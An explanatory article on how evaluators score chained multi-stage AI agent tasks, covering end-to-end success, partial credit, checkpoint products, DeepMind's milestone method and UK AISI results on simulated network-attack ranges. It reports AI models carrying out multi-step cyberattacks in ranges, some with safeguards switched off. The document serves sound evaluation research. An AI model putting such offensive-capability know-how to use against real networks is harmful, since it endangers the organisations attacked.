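# Scoring chained multi-stage tasks when an early failure blocks the later stages

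## What is a chained task, and why can one agent get three different scores?

A chained task is a test for an AI agent made up of stages, where the agent can attempt a later stage only after passing the earlier ones. For example, an agent that migrates a database has to change the structure of the tables before it can move records into them. An agent in a simulated attack on a company network has to get into the network before it can show what it would do inside. If an agent fails the first stage, evaluators can't observe how it would have done on the second. They handle this missing result in several ways, which can give the same agent very different scores. AI developers and governments rely on these scores when they decide whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

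### Agents, evaluations and stages

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, adapt as it works through tasks of several steps, and act on its environment (by creating files or using websites, for example) with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is a language model plus a program around it. The model decides what to do next, and the program, called a harness or scaffold, carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent always means testing both together.

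An agent evaluation gives an agent a task, lets it work, and then checks the resulting state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the grader checks the database for a reservation rather than relying on the agent's claim. Models also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators repeat each task and report the share of attempts that succeed.

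A stage is a part of the task with its own test for completion. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) say this test should be an acceptance condition, such as passing a set of software tests, rather than a count of turns or commands. One command may modify hundreds of files, and a stubborn bug may take many turns to find.

An early failure can block the later stages or make their results wrong. In the network simulation, the environment blocks them, since the agent cannot work on a machine it cannot reach. Sometimes the evaluators block them instead. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) stops a run at the first segment that the agent fails. In other tasks, the agent can continue after a failure, but the error affects later stages. *HEPTABench* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a particle-physics calculation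 that a physicist would normally do in six stages, where the fifth stage uses the particle lifetime from the first. An agent with the wrong lifetime can still finish, but its final answer will normally be wrong too.

An agent can therefore fail the whole task either before or during the stage that evaluators want to study. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, built a security task to test whether an agent can observe a piece of information, do other things, and use the information later. In one study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found the information in 65.5% of its runs when the evaluators sent it a message with no useful guidance. The other 34.5% of runs provide no evidence about the model's memory, because it never found the information it was supposed to remember.

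### Amount of work and depth of dependence

A long task is not necessarily a chained one. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renames with a four-stage migration in which each stage depends on the one before. The migration starts with a database's schema (the definition of its tables), then moves to the storage layer, the API through which other programs request data, and finally the client program. Peng and colleagues propose that benchmarks report both a task's length, measured as the number of stages an evaluator can check separately, and its dependency, measured as the number of stages on the longest chain of requirements. These values are 100 and 1 for the renames, and 4 and 4 for the migration.

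Adding steps to a task lowers the chance of complete success even when no step depends on another. An agent that gets each rename right 99% of the time, independently, gets all hundred right only 37% of the time. But after a mistake on the tenth rename, the agent can still attempt the remaining ninety and the evaluator can see how it does on them, whereas a mistake in the schema prevents the evaluator from seeing how the agent would do on any later stage.

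The number of turns an agent takes is a poor guide to either property. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that spends 50 actions on a short, simple task because it keeps failing at one part of it. Huang and colleagues tried to measure depth directly, in tasks where the agent types commands into a terminal. They defined depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the output of one before choosing the commands for the next. This is stricter than counting dependent stages. If an agent can write the whole four-stage migration as one script, without looking at anything in between, the migration's depth is one. To estimate depth, they told the agent how many turns it had, stopped it at that limit, and looked for the smallest limit at which a model still passed.

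Of the 296 automatically generated tasks that the audit's reference model could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns. One of the datasets, TMax, had a reported average of 16.3 turns per task, but a single turn was enough for nearly nine in ten of its solved tasks. The audit gives no turn counts for the 314 sampled tasks that the model did not solve, and some of those may well need many turns.

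An experiment in *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) suggests how much dependence between stages can matter. The researchers removed the prerequisites between the parts of 15 tasks on which the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had scored 0%, but kept the facts of each task. Success rose to 100%, and the average run fell from 50 turns, the maximum allowed, to 19. The model made only one attempt per task, and removing the prerequisites probably also removed some work, but the change is so large that the reduced work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

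### The chain rule

A full run is one attempt from the start of the task to its end, with nobody completing a stage for the agent. End-to-end success is the share of full runs that reach the final goal. If every stage is necessary, a rule from elementary probability connects it to the single stages. Let rᵢ be the conditional stage success in full runs, that is, the probability that the agent passes stage i given that it has passed all the stages before it. Then, for a task of n stages,

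end-to-end success = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Multiplying the stage pass rates gives the share of runs that pass every stage, however many stages there are, because the intermediate counts cancel. Suppose 1,000 runs start, 900 pass stage one, and 810 of those pass stage two. Then r₁ is 900/1,000 and r₂ is 810/900. The 900s cancel when we multiply them, leaving 810/1,000, the share of runs that passed both stages.

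The rule requires that no run can reach the goal by skipping a stage, and that each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier stages. The stages do not have to be independent. Suppose a task has two stages and an agent understands the software in half of its runs. It passes both stages in those runs and fails the first stage in the rest. Then r₁ is 0.5, and r₂ is 1 because every run that reaches stage two passes it. The product is 0.5, which is the correct success rate, even though success at both stages depends entirely on whether the agent understands the software.

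People often make mistakes when averaging scores over several tasks. Peng and colleagues advise multiplying the stage pass rates within each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent passes each of the two stages of an easy task 90% of the time and each of the two stages of a hard task 10% of the time. It completes the easy task in 81% of runs and the hard one in 1%, an average of 41%. Averaging each stage's pass rate across the two tasks first gives 50% per stage, and multiplying those gives 25%.

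### Full runs, supplied checkpoints and formulas

Evaluators can score a chained task from full runs, from prepared states, or from a formula.

In full runs, evaluators may score only whether the agent reaches the goal, or they may also give credit at grading points along the way, where a check confirms that the agent has got that far. This credit adds up to a partial-progress score, such as the average number of stages completed.

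With supplied checkpoints, evaluators start the agent from a prepared state in which the earlier stages are already done. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of dangerous capabilities often work this way, and describes a method that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Because complete successes are rare, the evaluators divide the task into ordered milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state at each one. The success rate at stage i from a supplied checkpoint, written qᵢ, is then used in place of rᵢ, and the product of all the qᵢ, called the checkpoint product, is used as an estimate of end-to-end success. Many benchmark builders also use the word "checkpoint" for a grading point, which the agent reaches by its own work.

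The formulas are compounding-error models, which predict success on a long task from a failure rate per step or per unit of length. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, contains the simplest version. An agent that passes each of 12 independent checks with probability 0.95 passes all 12 with probability 0.95¹², or about 54%. This version assumes independence and uses a single probability in place of the chain rule's separate conditional probabilities.

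### One agent, three scores

Consider an agent that faces a chain of five stages and is good at all of them but the third. Assume for now that it does equally well at a stage whether it got there by itself or started from a supplied checkpoint. (Peng and colleagues have a measure for the mismatch when this fails, the horizon residual.)

| Stage | Conditional stage success | Full runs, out of 1,000, that pass it |
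|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 900 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 810 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 162 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 146 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 131 |

End-to-end success, which is how often the agent finishes the whole task without help, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.131, or 13%.

The average share of stages completed in full runs comes from adding up the right-hand column. Before it fails or finishes, the agent completes an average of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.162 + 0.146 + 0.131 = 2.149 of the 5 stages, or 43%.

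The average stage score from supplied checkpoints is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.76, or 76%. It measures how well the agent does at a typical stage when all the earlier stages have been completed for it.

All three scores correctly describe the same agent. Of the 869 runs that fail, 648 fail at stage three. This makes it the bottleneck stage, the one whose low success rate accounts for most of the failures. Its position affects only the share of stages completed, which would drop from 43% to 16% if the weak stage came first and rise to 65% if it came last. In either case, end-to-end success would stay at 13% and the stage average at 76%. A compounding-error model that applies the stage average to all five stages gives an end-to-end success rate of 0.76⁵, or 25%, almost double the true rate.

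Published results show similar gaps. Huang and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 105 terminal tasks of three to six segments each. It passed 47% of its runs and completed 70% of the segments on average, and its success rates on the segments it reached had a geometric mean of 0.88. All three figures come from full runs, so the 0.88 is not a checkpoint score, but it does illustrate the chain rule, since 0.88⁶ is 46%, close to the 47% of runs that passed all six segments. The weakest model they tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, had a geometric mean of 0.74 and passed all six segments in 16% of runs. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where coding agents extend a piece of software through a series of requests, 62.7% of runs across all agents passed the first stage and 28.5% passed the whole chain.

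The choice of score matters for capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or a government has said it will require stronger safeguards. Someone who sees 13% for the five-stage agent may well conclude that it cannot do the task, while someone who sees 76% may well conclude that it nearly can. If a person with the right skill did stage three for the agent, it would complete all four of the other stages 66% of the time.

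Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can also be read in more than one way. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps (69%). The model did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves operational technology (the systems that run industrial equipment). But it got stuck in sections on ordinary IT, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. In a later AISI test, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

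## What do scores from full runs measure?

Full runs yield two kinds of score: end-to-end success and partial progress. For both, a run ends when the agent reaches the goal, gives up, or runs out of time or budget.

### End-to-end success

End-to-end success is the most direct score for a chained task. Evaluators don't have to decide how much each stage is worth or assume anything about how success at one stage affects success at the next. The score is also unbiased, meaning that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times, their average result would approach the agent's true success rate. That rate applies only to the setup they tested, including the model version, harness, starting position, and time or token limit.

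Low success rates take many runs to estimate. The five-stage agent described earlier finishes 13% of its runs, so about 25% of ten-run tests (0.87¹⁰) would have no successes. Evaluators would need 22 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Suppose evaluators see zero successes in ten runs. An agent with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten only about 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 26%. The result is good evidence against a success rate of 50% but weak evidence against one of 20%. Three successes in ten also leave a wide range, with a 95% interval from roughly 7% to 65%.

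When every run fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Evaluators need 59 straight failures to bring it below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Token costs do not always rule out this many runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one run of 100 million tokens in a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, the tokens for 59 runs would cost about $5,000, plus the cost of staff time and computers for the simulation.

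These intervals account for chance differences between runs of the same task, but not for differences between tasks. Ten runs on one simulated network can't show how the agent would do on a different network, even if the ten results are similar. AISI therefore treats model comparisons on its few simulated networks as weaker evidence than comparisons on its 70 shorter tasks.

### Credit for partial progress

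In the simplest partial-progress score, evaluators put one grading point at the end of each stage and give every stage equal credit. For a chain of n stages, the expected score is then

(r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂…rₙ) / n

Each term is the share of runs that get at least that far. The last term is the end-to-end success rate, which is the 43% calculated earlier for the five-stage agent.

Benchmark designers use more elaborate versions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave 17 models 46 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing broken software. When a run ends, a grading program inspects the files and outputs that the agent has left behind and gives each of K subtasks a score sₖ between 0 and 1. The score for the task is the weighted average

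R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

The weights are equal unless the designers want the final goal to count for more. Some subtasks are scored as pass or fail, and others as a fraction, such as the share of game levels the agent won.

Li and colleagues count a task as solved if R is at least 0.95. If a task has K equally weighted pass-or-fail subtasks, an agent that misses one scores 1 − 1/K, which reaches 0.95 only when there are at least 20 subtasks. In a task with fewer subtasks, the 0.95 mark mostly allows for small shortfalls on subtasks that give partial credit. Still, the best model, xAI's Grok 4.5, solved 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%) at this mark, but only 9 (19.6%) with a perfect score. Its average R was 0.51. Each model attempted each task once, and if the 46 tasks are a sample of similar work, 13 successes are compatible with a true rate from about one in six to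 more than two in five. The scores are also low partly because Li and colleagues adjusted the tasks until they were hard for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 everyday and professional computer tasks, averaging 27.25 grading points each. A person who knows the software needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. The designers check the computer's final state against all the grading points, in no fixed order, because a task may have several valid routes. An agent therefore loses credit for work it later undoes, and it can get credit for a late item after missing an early one. This is fair to unusual solutions, but the total doesn't show where an agent went wrong. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. On the longest tasks, full completion fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high.

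The gap was wider in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a benchmark called KNOWS. Its 110 tasks require an agent to find information on the web and turn it into a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Each task has several grading points, each made up of several smaller checks, so evaluators can count progress strictly or loosely. One task, a school presentation on the history of video games, has 22 checks across four grading points. An agent that fails one check in each grading point passes 18 of the 22 checks, or 82%, but it passes none of the grading points and fails the task. The best agent fully completed fewer than 3% of the tasks but scored between about 35% and 70% on three measures of partial completion.

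Gill and colleagues also examined the agents' output and found that it was often unusable. A slide deck with badly placed images could be useless to the person who asked for it even if the agent passed more than half of the other checks.

An average partial score includes the runs that fully succeeded, so removing them shows how far the failures got. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on OSWorld and completed 20.6% of the tasks, so it must have averaged about 43% on the rest. The same calculation for Grok 4.5, counting perfect scores as completions, gives 39%. These failures fell well short of the goal on average, but individual runs varied widely. Across all 17 models, Li and colleagues counted 241 runs that scored below 0.05, 90 that scored from 0.75 up to the pass mark, and 50 that passed.

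Grading errors affect full success much more than partial success. On KNOWS, the automatic graders agreed with a human expert on 82% of a sample of 100 judgments. Suppose a grader wrongly failed 2% of correct items. A perfect presentation with 22 checks would then fail the task 36% of the time, while its partial score would drop by only two percentage points on average. Some failures on KNOWS may therefore be grading errors, although Gill and colleagues did correct each grading program until it gave full marks to a reference answer. Grading errors are less of a problem when a chain's goal is a single fact that a program can check, such as whether the agent obtained a particular file.

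### The position of the hard stage

A partial-progress score counts stages that the agent never attempted as failures, so the score depends on where the hard stage comes. The table below shows how the five-stage agent's run counts change as the hard stage moves.

| Position of the hard stage | Runs out of 1,000 that pass stages 1 to 5 | Average share of stages completed | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
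| First | 200, 180, 162, 146, 131 | 16% | 13% |
| Third | 900, 810, 162, 146, 131 | 43% | 13% |
| Last | 900, 810, 729, 656, 131 | 65% | 13% |

The agent has the same skills in every row. The average share differs because r₁ appears in all five terms of its formula and r₅ in only one. A low pass rate at the first stage therefore reduces the credit for every stage, while a low pass rate at the last stage reduces only that stage's credit.

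The same effect distorts measurements of improvement. Suppose a new version of the agent passes the hard stage 40% of the time instead of 20%. End-to-end success doubles to 26% regardless of where the hard stage falls. If the hard stage comes first, the average share of stages completed also doubles, from 16% to 33%. If it comes last, the average rises only from 65% to 67%, and evaluators relying on it might miss that the agent now finishes twice as often.

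Evaluators can avoid much of this confusion by reporting a pass rate for each stage, together with the number of runs that reached it. A ten-run test of the original agent, with the hard stage third, might turn out like this:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed it | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 55–100% |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 89% | 52–100% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 3–65% |
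| 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 16–100% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1–99% |

The average share of stages completed in this test is 44%, but that figure doesn't show where the runs stopped. The table shows that most stopped at stage three, so the test provides almost no information about stages four and five. In about one in six ten-run tests of this agent, no run would reach stage four. Evaluators would need about 62 full runs to get ten attempts at stage four.

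Pass rates for each stage show where an agent fails but not why. Each rate also covers only the runs that reached that stage, which may differ from the runs that failed earlier. For example, a run that passed stage three may have started with an unusually good plan, and the same plan may help it at stage four.

### AISI's cyber ranges

The 32-step attack described earlier takes place in The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks that AISI calls cyber ranges. It has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. A run begins with the agent already connected to the network, so even a complete success doesn't show that the agent could break in, which could be the hardest stage against a real target.

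In an April 2026 test, Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished it before, according to AISI. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The three finished runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 total steps, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three finished runs. The average of 22 doesn't show where any single run ended, though it could give the impression that the model usually stopped about two-thirds of the way through.

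OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had almost the same average as Mythos Preview, with both at around 22 steps with 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 3 of 10. With so few runs, neither the gap between those two results nor the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is evidence of a difference in ability.

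The later AISI post also reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. However, two agents with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes out of ten about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is stronger evidence of improvement.

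Cooling Tower, which has 7 steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, illustrates the problem of unobserved stages. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so AISI was right to draw no conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower three times, which shows that it can handle the industrial stages but not whether the first version could have.

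AISI found a similar limit when it looked at where runs stop. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI cautioned that it could not tell from the record of steps whether the model lacked the security skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and keep going over a long attack. The difference matters because a person or a specialised tool might supply a missing skill, but help with step 12 may not get the model much further if it loses track of long tasks.

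All these results depend on how many tokens AISI allowed. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per run, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A run that hits the limit shows only that the model didn't finish within that limit. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens used, so readers can see whether progress has levelled off. The curves for three older models are based on fewer runs at high token counts, because AISI made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million.

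On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI sets a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Time limits have a similar effect. Of the 660 failed runs that Li and colleagues classified, 518 ended when the agent reached its 90-minute limit. Most of these runs were not close to finishing, since their average score was 0.35 or lower for every model.

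### A range without a planned route

By December 2026, the best models had gone well beyond these results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no route deliberately left for the agent to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do without them.

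Twelve successes in twelve runs give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 78% on the success rate, and eleven in eleven give 76%. These few runs are enough to conclude firmly that both Astra models usually succeed in this setup. Success rates don't separate the two models, and partial credit wouldn't either, since every finished run earned all of it, but the time they took does. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

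The starting position was easier than AISI had intended. A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that were supposed to stand in the way. This removed or weakened an early stage of the chain, so the 12 out of 12 is an estimate of success at the rest of it. The success rate from the intended start could be lower. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test starts from outside the network separately from starts with an existing foothold.

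Even with this problem and no human defenders, the result is not an upper limit on what the models can do. AISI described it as "a floor, not a ceiling", and noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A zero from that model should therefore be interpreted as cautiously as the earlier failures on Cooling Tower.

Zero Energy also shows why partial progress is hard to score on some chained tasks. In The Last Ones, the designers built the route and could count its steps. When agents have to find their own route, there may be no agreed list of steps. Evaluators could still give credit for reaching certain machines, but an agent that found a better route around those machines would lose that credit.

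### When partial credit is useful

Partial credit is most useful when every model fails. Before April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones end to end, though some got much further than others. Completion rates alone would not have distinguished a model that stopped at the first step from Claude Opus 4.6, which completed half of the steps on average. People who have to prepare for dangerous capabilities benefit from knowing about that progress before the first complete success.

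Li and colleagues make the same case for their benchmark. Ten of their 17 models had no perfect score on any task, so a strict count would leave all ten tied. One of these models, Kimi K2.6, solved no tasks even at a threshold of 0.95, but it came close on five, with a best score of 0.94. Partial scores can therefore separate models that tie on full success. Among the models that solved exactly one task, the average score ranged from 0.27 to 0.32, but with one attempt at each of 46 tasks, a gap of 0.05 could easily be luck.

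Partial scores also vary less from test to test, relative to their size. Over ten runs of the five-stage agent, the estimated average share of stages completed is 43%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The estimated end-to-end success rate is 13%, with a standard error of 11 points, almost as large as the rate itself. But the average share of stages completed doesn't measure end-to-end success, and no general formula converts it into a success rate, as the table of hard-stage positions shows.

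The strongest objection to partial credit is that the score depends on how evaluators choose to divide and weight the stages. The five-stage agent scores 43% when the stages have equal weight. With the same performance, it would score 32% if the last stage counted four times as much as each of the others. It would score 64% if evaluators instead divided the first stage into five small grading points, which the agent passes or fails together. The same issue arises in The Last Ones, where *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into 9 milestones and scores progress by milestone. Unless the milestones are evenly spaced, an agent's share of milestones will differ from its share of steps.

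Easy stages make the problem worse, because an agent can earn a lot of credit for work it was sure to complete. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by giving little weight to the simple checks that the agent can see and most of the weight to harder, hidden ones. Badly designed grading points can even reward the wrong result. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route.

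Partial credit can also reverse the order of two agents. Suppose one agent always passes the first four stages of a five-stage task and always fails the last. It scores 80% for partial progress and 0% for end-to-end success. Another agent fails the first stage in 70% of its runs and completes the whole task in the other 30%, so it scores 30% on both measures. The second agent has the lower partial score but is the only one that can finish the task alone. The first might be just as dangerous when used by someone who can do the last stage, but a reader can't tell from its 80% score that it lacks only that stage. In the results of Li and colleagues, rankings by average score and by tasks solved broadly agreed but were not interchangeable, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order).

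## What do scores from supplied checkpoints measure?

Supplied checkpoints let evaluators test late stages that few full runs reach. They can see the five-stage agent attempt stage four ten times by running ten trials from a checkpoint, rather than about 62 full runs. The scores measure how well the agent performs from a prepared position, which may be easier or harder than the one it would have reached by itself.

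### How evaluators measure a stage

Evaluators split the task into ordered stages and write a test for each one. In the database migration, the test for the schema stage could be a program that checks the new tables. Evaluators then prepare a starting state for every stage after the first. This state includes the files, the running programs, and whatever record of the earlier work the agent will see, such as a list of past commands or a short summary.

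The prepared state can come from a person or from the agent. A person can write a reference solution, often called a golden solution, and save the environment after each stage. Evaluators can also let the agent work, save the state whenever it passes a stage, and start later trials from those states. The agent's own states are closer to what happens in a full run, but evaluators need a reference solution to test stages that the agent has never reached.

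Finally, the evaluators start the agent N times from each state and stop each trial when the agent passes the stage, fails it or runs out of budget. They estimate qᵢ as the share of trials in which the agent passes.

Peng and colleagues recommend that evaluators declare in advance each checkpoint's environment state, the history the agent can see, the information they reveal to it, and its budget for the stage. An agent that gets a summary of the earlier work may pass more often than one that has to read the files, so the two setups measure different things. Peng and colleagues also want evaluators to calculate the checkpoint product before any full runs. Otherwise, evaluators could keep redrawing the stages until the prediction fits the results.

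The prepared states must also be ones that a single run could produce. Suppose the reference solution stores customers' addresses in a separate table, while the agent would have put them in the customer table. Both designs pass the schema test. But if stage two starts from the reference design, q₂ measures work on a database the agent would not have built, and multiplying it by q₁ combines two different runs. For tasks with many valid designs, Peng and colleagues suggest replacing the product with a simulation that only moves between compatible states.

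### The average, the lowest stage and the product

For the five-stage agent, the average of the stage scores is 76%, the lowest is 20%, and the product is 13%.

The average measures performance on a typical stage and is of little use for predicting whether the agent would finish the whole task. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) makes this point about a similar measurement, in which the researchers restored the correct state before each of the agent's decisions. The paper warns that the resulting accuracy is "not an autonomous success rate" and reports success in full runs separately.

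The stage with the lowest score is the bottleneck. The product of the stage scores can't exceed that score, so a low score at one stage can seem to rule out danger. But with few trials per stage, the lowest score tends to underestimate the agent's true success rate at that stage. If the true rate is 50% at each of five stages and evaluators run ten trials per stage, the lowest of the five estimates will average about 32%. Evaluators can correct for this by running new trials at the lowest-scoring stage and estimating its success rate from those alone.

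Only the product estimates end-to-end success, and the estimate is good only if the agent does about as well from the checkpoints as it would in full runs. Small mismatches compound, so if every qᵢ is 1.1 times the matching rᵢ, the product for five stages is 61% too high. The product is also zero if any stage has no successes, and a stage with a true success rate of 20% has about an 11% chance of failing all ten trials in a ten-trial test.

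### Google DeepMind's milestone method

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models for skills such as persuasion, cyberattacks and self-proliferation (spreading and sustaining themselves without human help). They used the checkpoint product in what is now called the milestone method, after their word for a stage. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* describes their procedure as a series of fallbacks.

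They started with full runs and used the success rate if any run succeeded. If none did, they used the checkpoint product, with prepared states from a human-written solution. One of their tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, suits this method well because the agent has to download the software, create a wallet and then generate an address, and no other order seems possible.

Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian estimate for each stage, which avoids treating zero successes as proof that success is impossible. They began with a uniform prior, meaning that they considered every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before seeing any results. After s successes in N trials, the mean estimate is then

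(s + 1) / (N + 2)

Zero successes in ten trials gives 1/12, or about 8%, and ten in ten gives 11/12, or about 92%. Combining each stage's range of plausible rates also gives an interval for the product of the rates.

With few trials, the prior has a large effect on the estimate for a long chain. An agent that passes all ten trials at each of five stages gets an overall estimate of only 65%, compared with 95% if it passes 100 out of 100 at each. An agent that fails all ten trials at every stage gets about 0.0004%. That last figure is less precise than it looks, because the prior and the number of trials determine it entirely.

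If the agent made no progress at a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the model produces N possible next steps, and the evaluators sort them by the probability the model assigns them, highest first. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first step that seems likely to make progress. Picking item i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help and multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first item, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

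The last fallback was to calculate how likely the model was to write the human solution word for word. This gives a lower bound on the success rate, but it could be many orders of magnitude too low, because it ignores every other way of solving the task.

### Why splitting a task reduces random error

Splitting a task gives a more stable estimate because evaluators can observe success at each stage even when success at the whole task is extremely rare. To compare the methods, suppose that qᵢ equals rᵢ at every stage, and let aᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)/qᵢ be the odds of failing stage i. The relative variance of an estimate is its variance divided by the square of the true success rate. With N full runs, it is

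[(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂) … (1 + aₙ) − 1] / N

With N trials at each stage, it is approximately

(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / N

Expanding the first formula gives the sum in the second plus extra terms such as a₁a₂, which are the error that splitting removes. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) prove in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the estimate from split stages never has the larger variance. Splitting reduces the variance a lot if several stages are hard, but only a little if one is.

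| | Five stages at 0.2 | Four stages at 0.9, one at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end success | 0.032% | 13% |
| Relative variance, N full runs | 3,124/N | 6.6/N |
| Relative variance, N trials per stage | 20/N | 4.4/N |
| Relative variance, full runs with the same total of stage attempts | 781/N | 4.0/N |

In the first case, 100 full runs would have a 97% chance of including no successes. With 100 trials per stage, the typical error is about 45% of the true rate, so evaluators could at least tell that the rate is a few hundredths of a percent. In the second case, the five-stage agent from earlier, the typical error falls only from 26% to 21% of the true rate.

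This small gain disappears when the two methods are compared at equal effort. N trials at each of five stages make 5N stage attempts, while a full run of the five-stage agent attempts only about three stages on average. If every stage attempt takes the same effort, evaluators could do 1.66N full runs instead, which would give a slightly better estimate. Splitting would help only if they ran more trials on the hard stage. Using 60% of the 5N attempts on stage three and 10% on each of the others would lower the relative variance to 2.2/N, though evaluators would need some early trials to find out which stage is hard.

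*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* reports a simulation of a two-stage task with a success rate of 1 in 20 at each stage. Running 100 trials per stage gave a variance 9.5 times lower than 100 full runs. The post treats the two options as requiring about the same effort because each stage is only part of the task. But 95 of the 100 full runs would fail at stage one, so the full runs would include only about 105 stage attempts, compared with 200 for the split version. With equal numbers of attempts, the reduction is closer to fivefold. The simulations also show diminishing returns from further splitting, with eight stages working almost as well as sixteen.

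All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent and cover the states that matter. If evaluators start 100 trials from a single saved state, they learn a lot about that state but nothing about how results vary between states.

### Methods that engineers use for rare failures

Engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that a well-designed structure will fail. If a building fails in one out of a million simulated storms, simulating storms at random will rarely show a failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains that subset simulation, which Au and Beck published in 2001, turns the rare failure into a series of more common events, each of which can happen only if the one before it does. Engineers could estimate how often the building sways past a first mark, then how often it goes on to pass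 a second mark, and so on. If there are six such estimates and each is one in ten, the estimated chance of failure is their product, one in a million.

Multilevel splitting, an older related method, copies the simulated runs that get past one level and continues each copy separately, so that many runs attempt the next level. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) traces the method to 1950s work on particles passing through material and on the shapes of long molecules.

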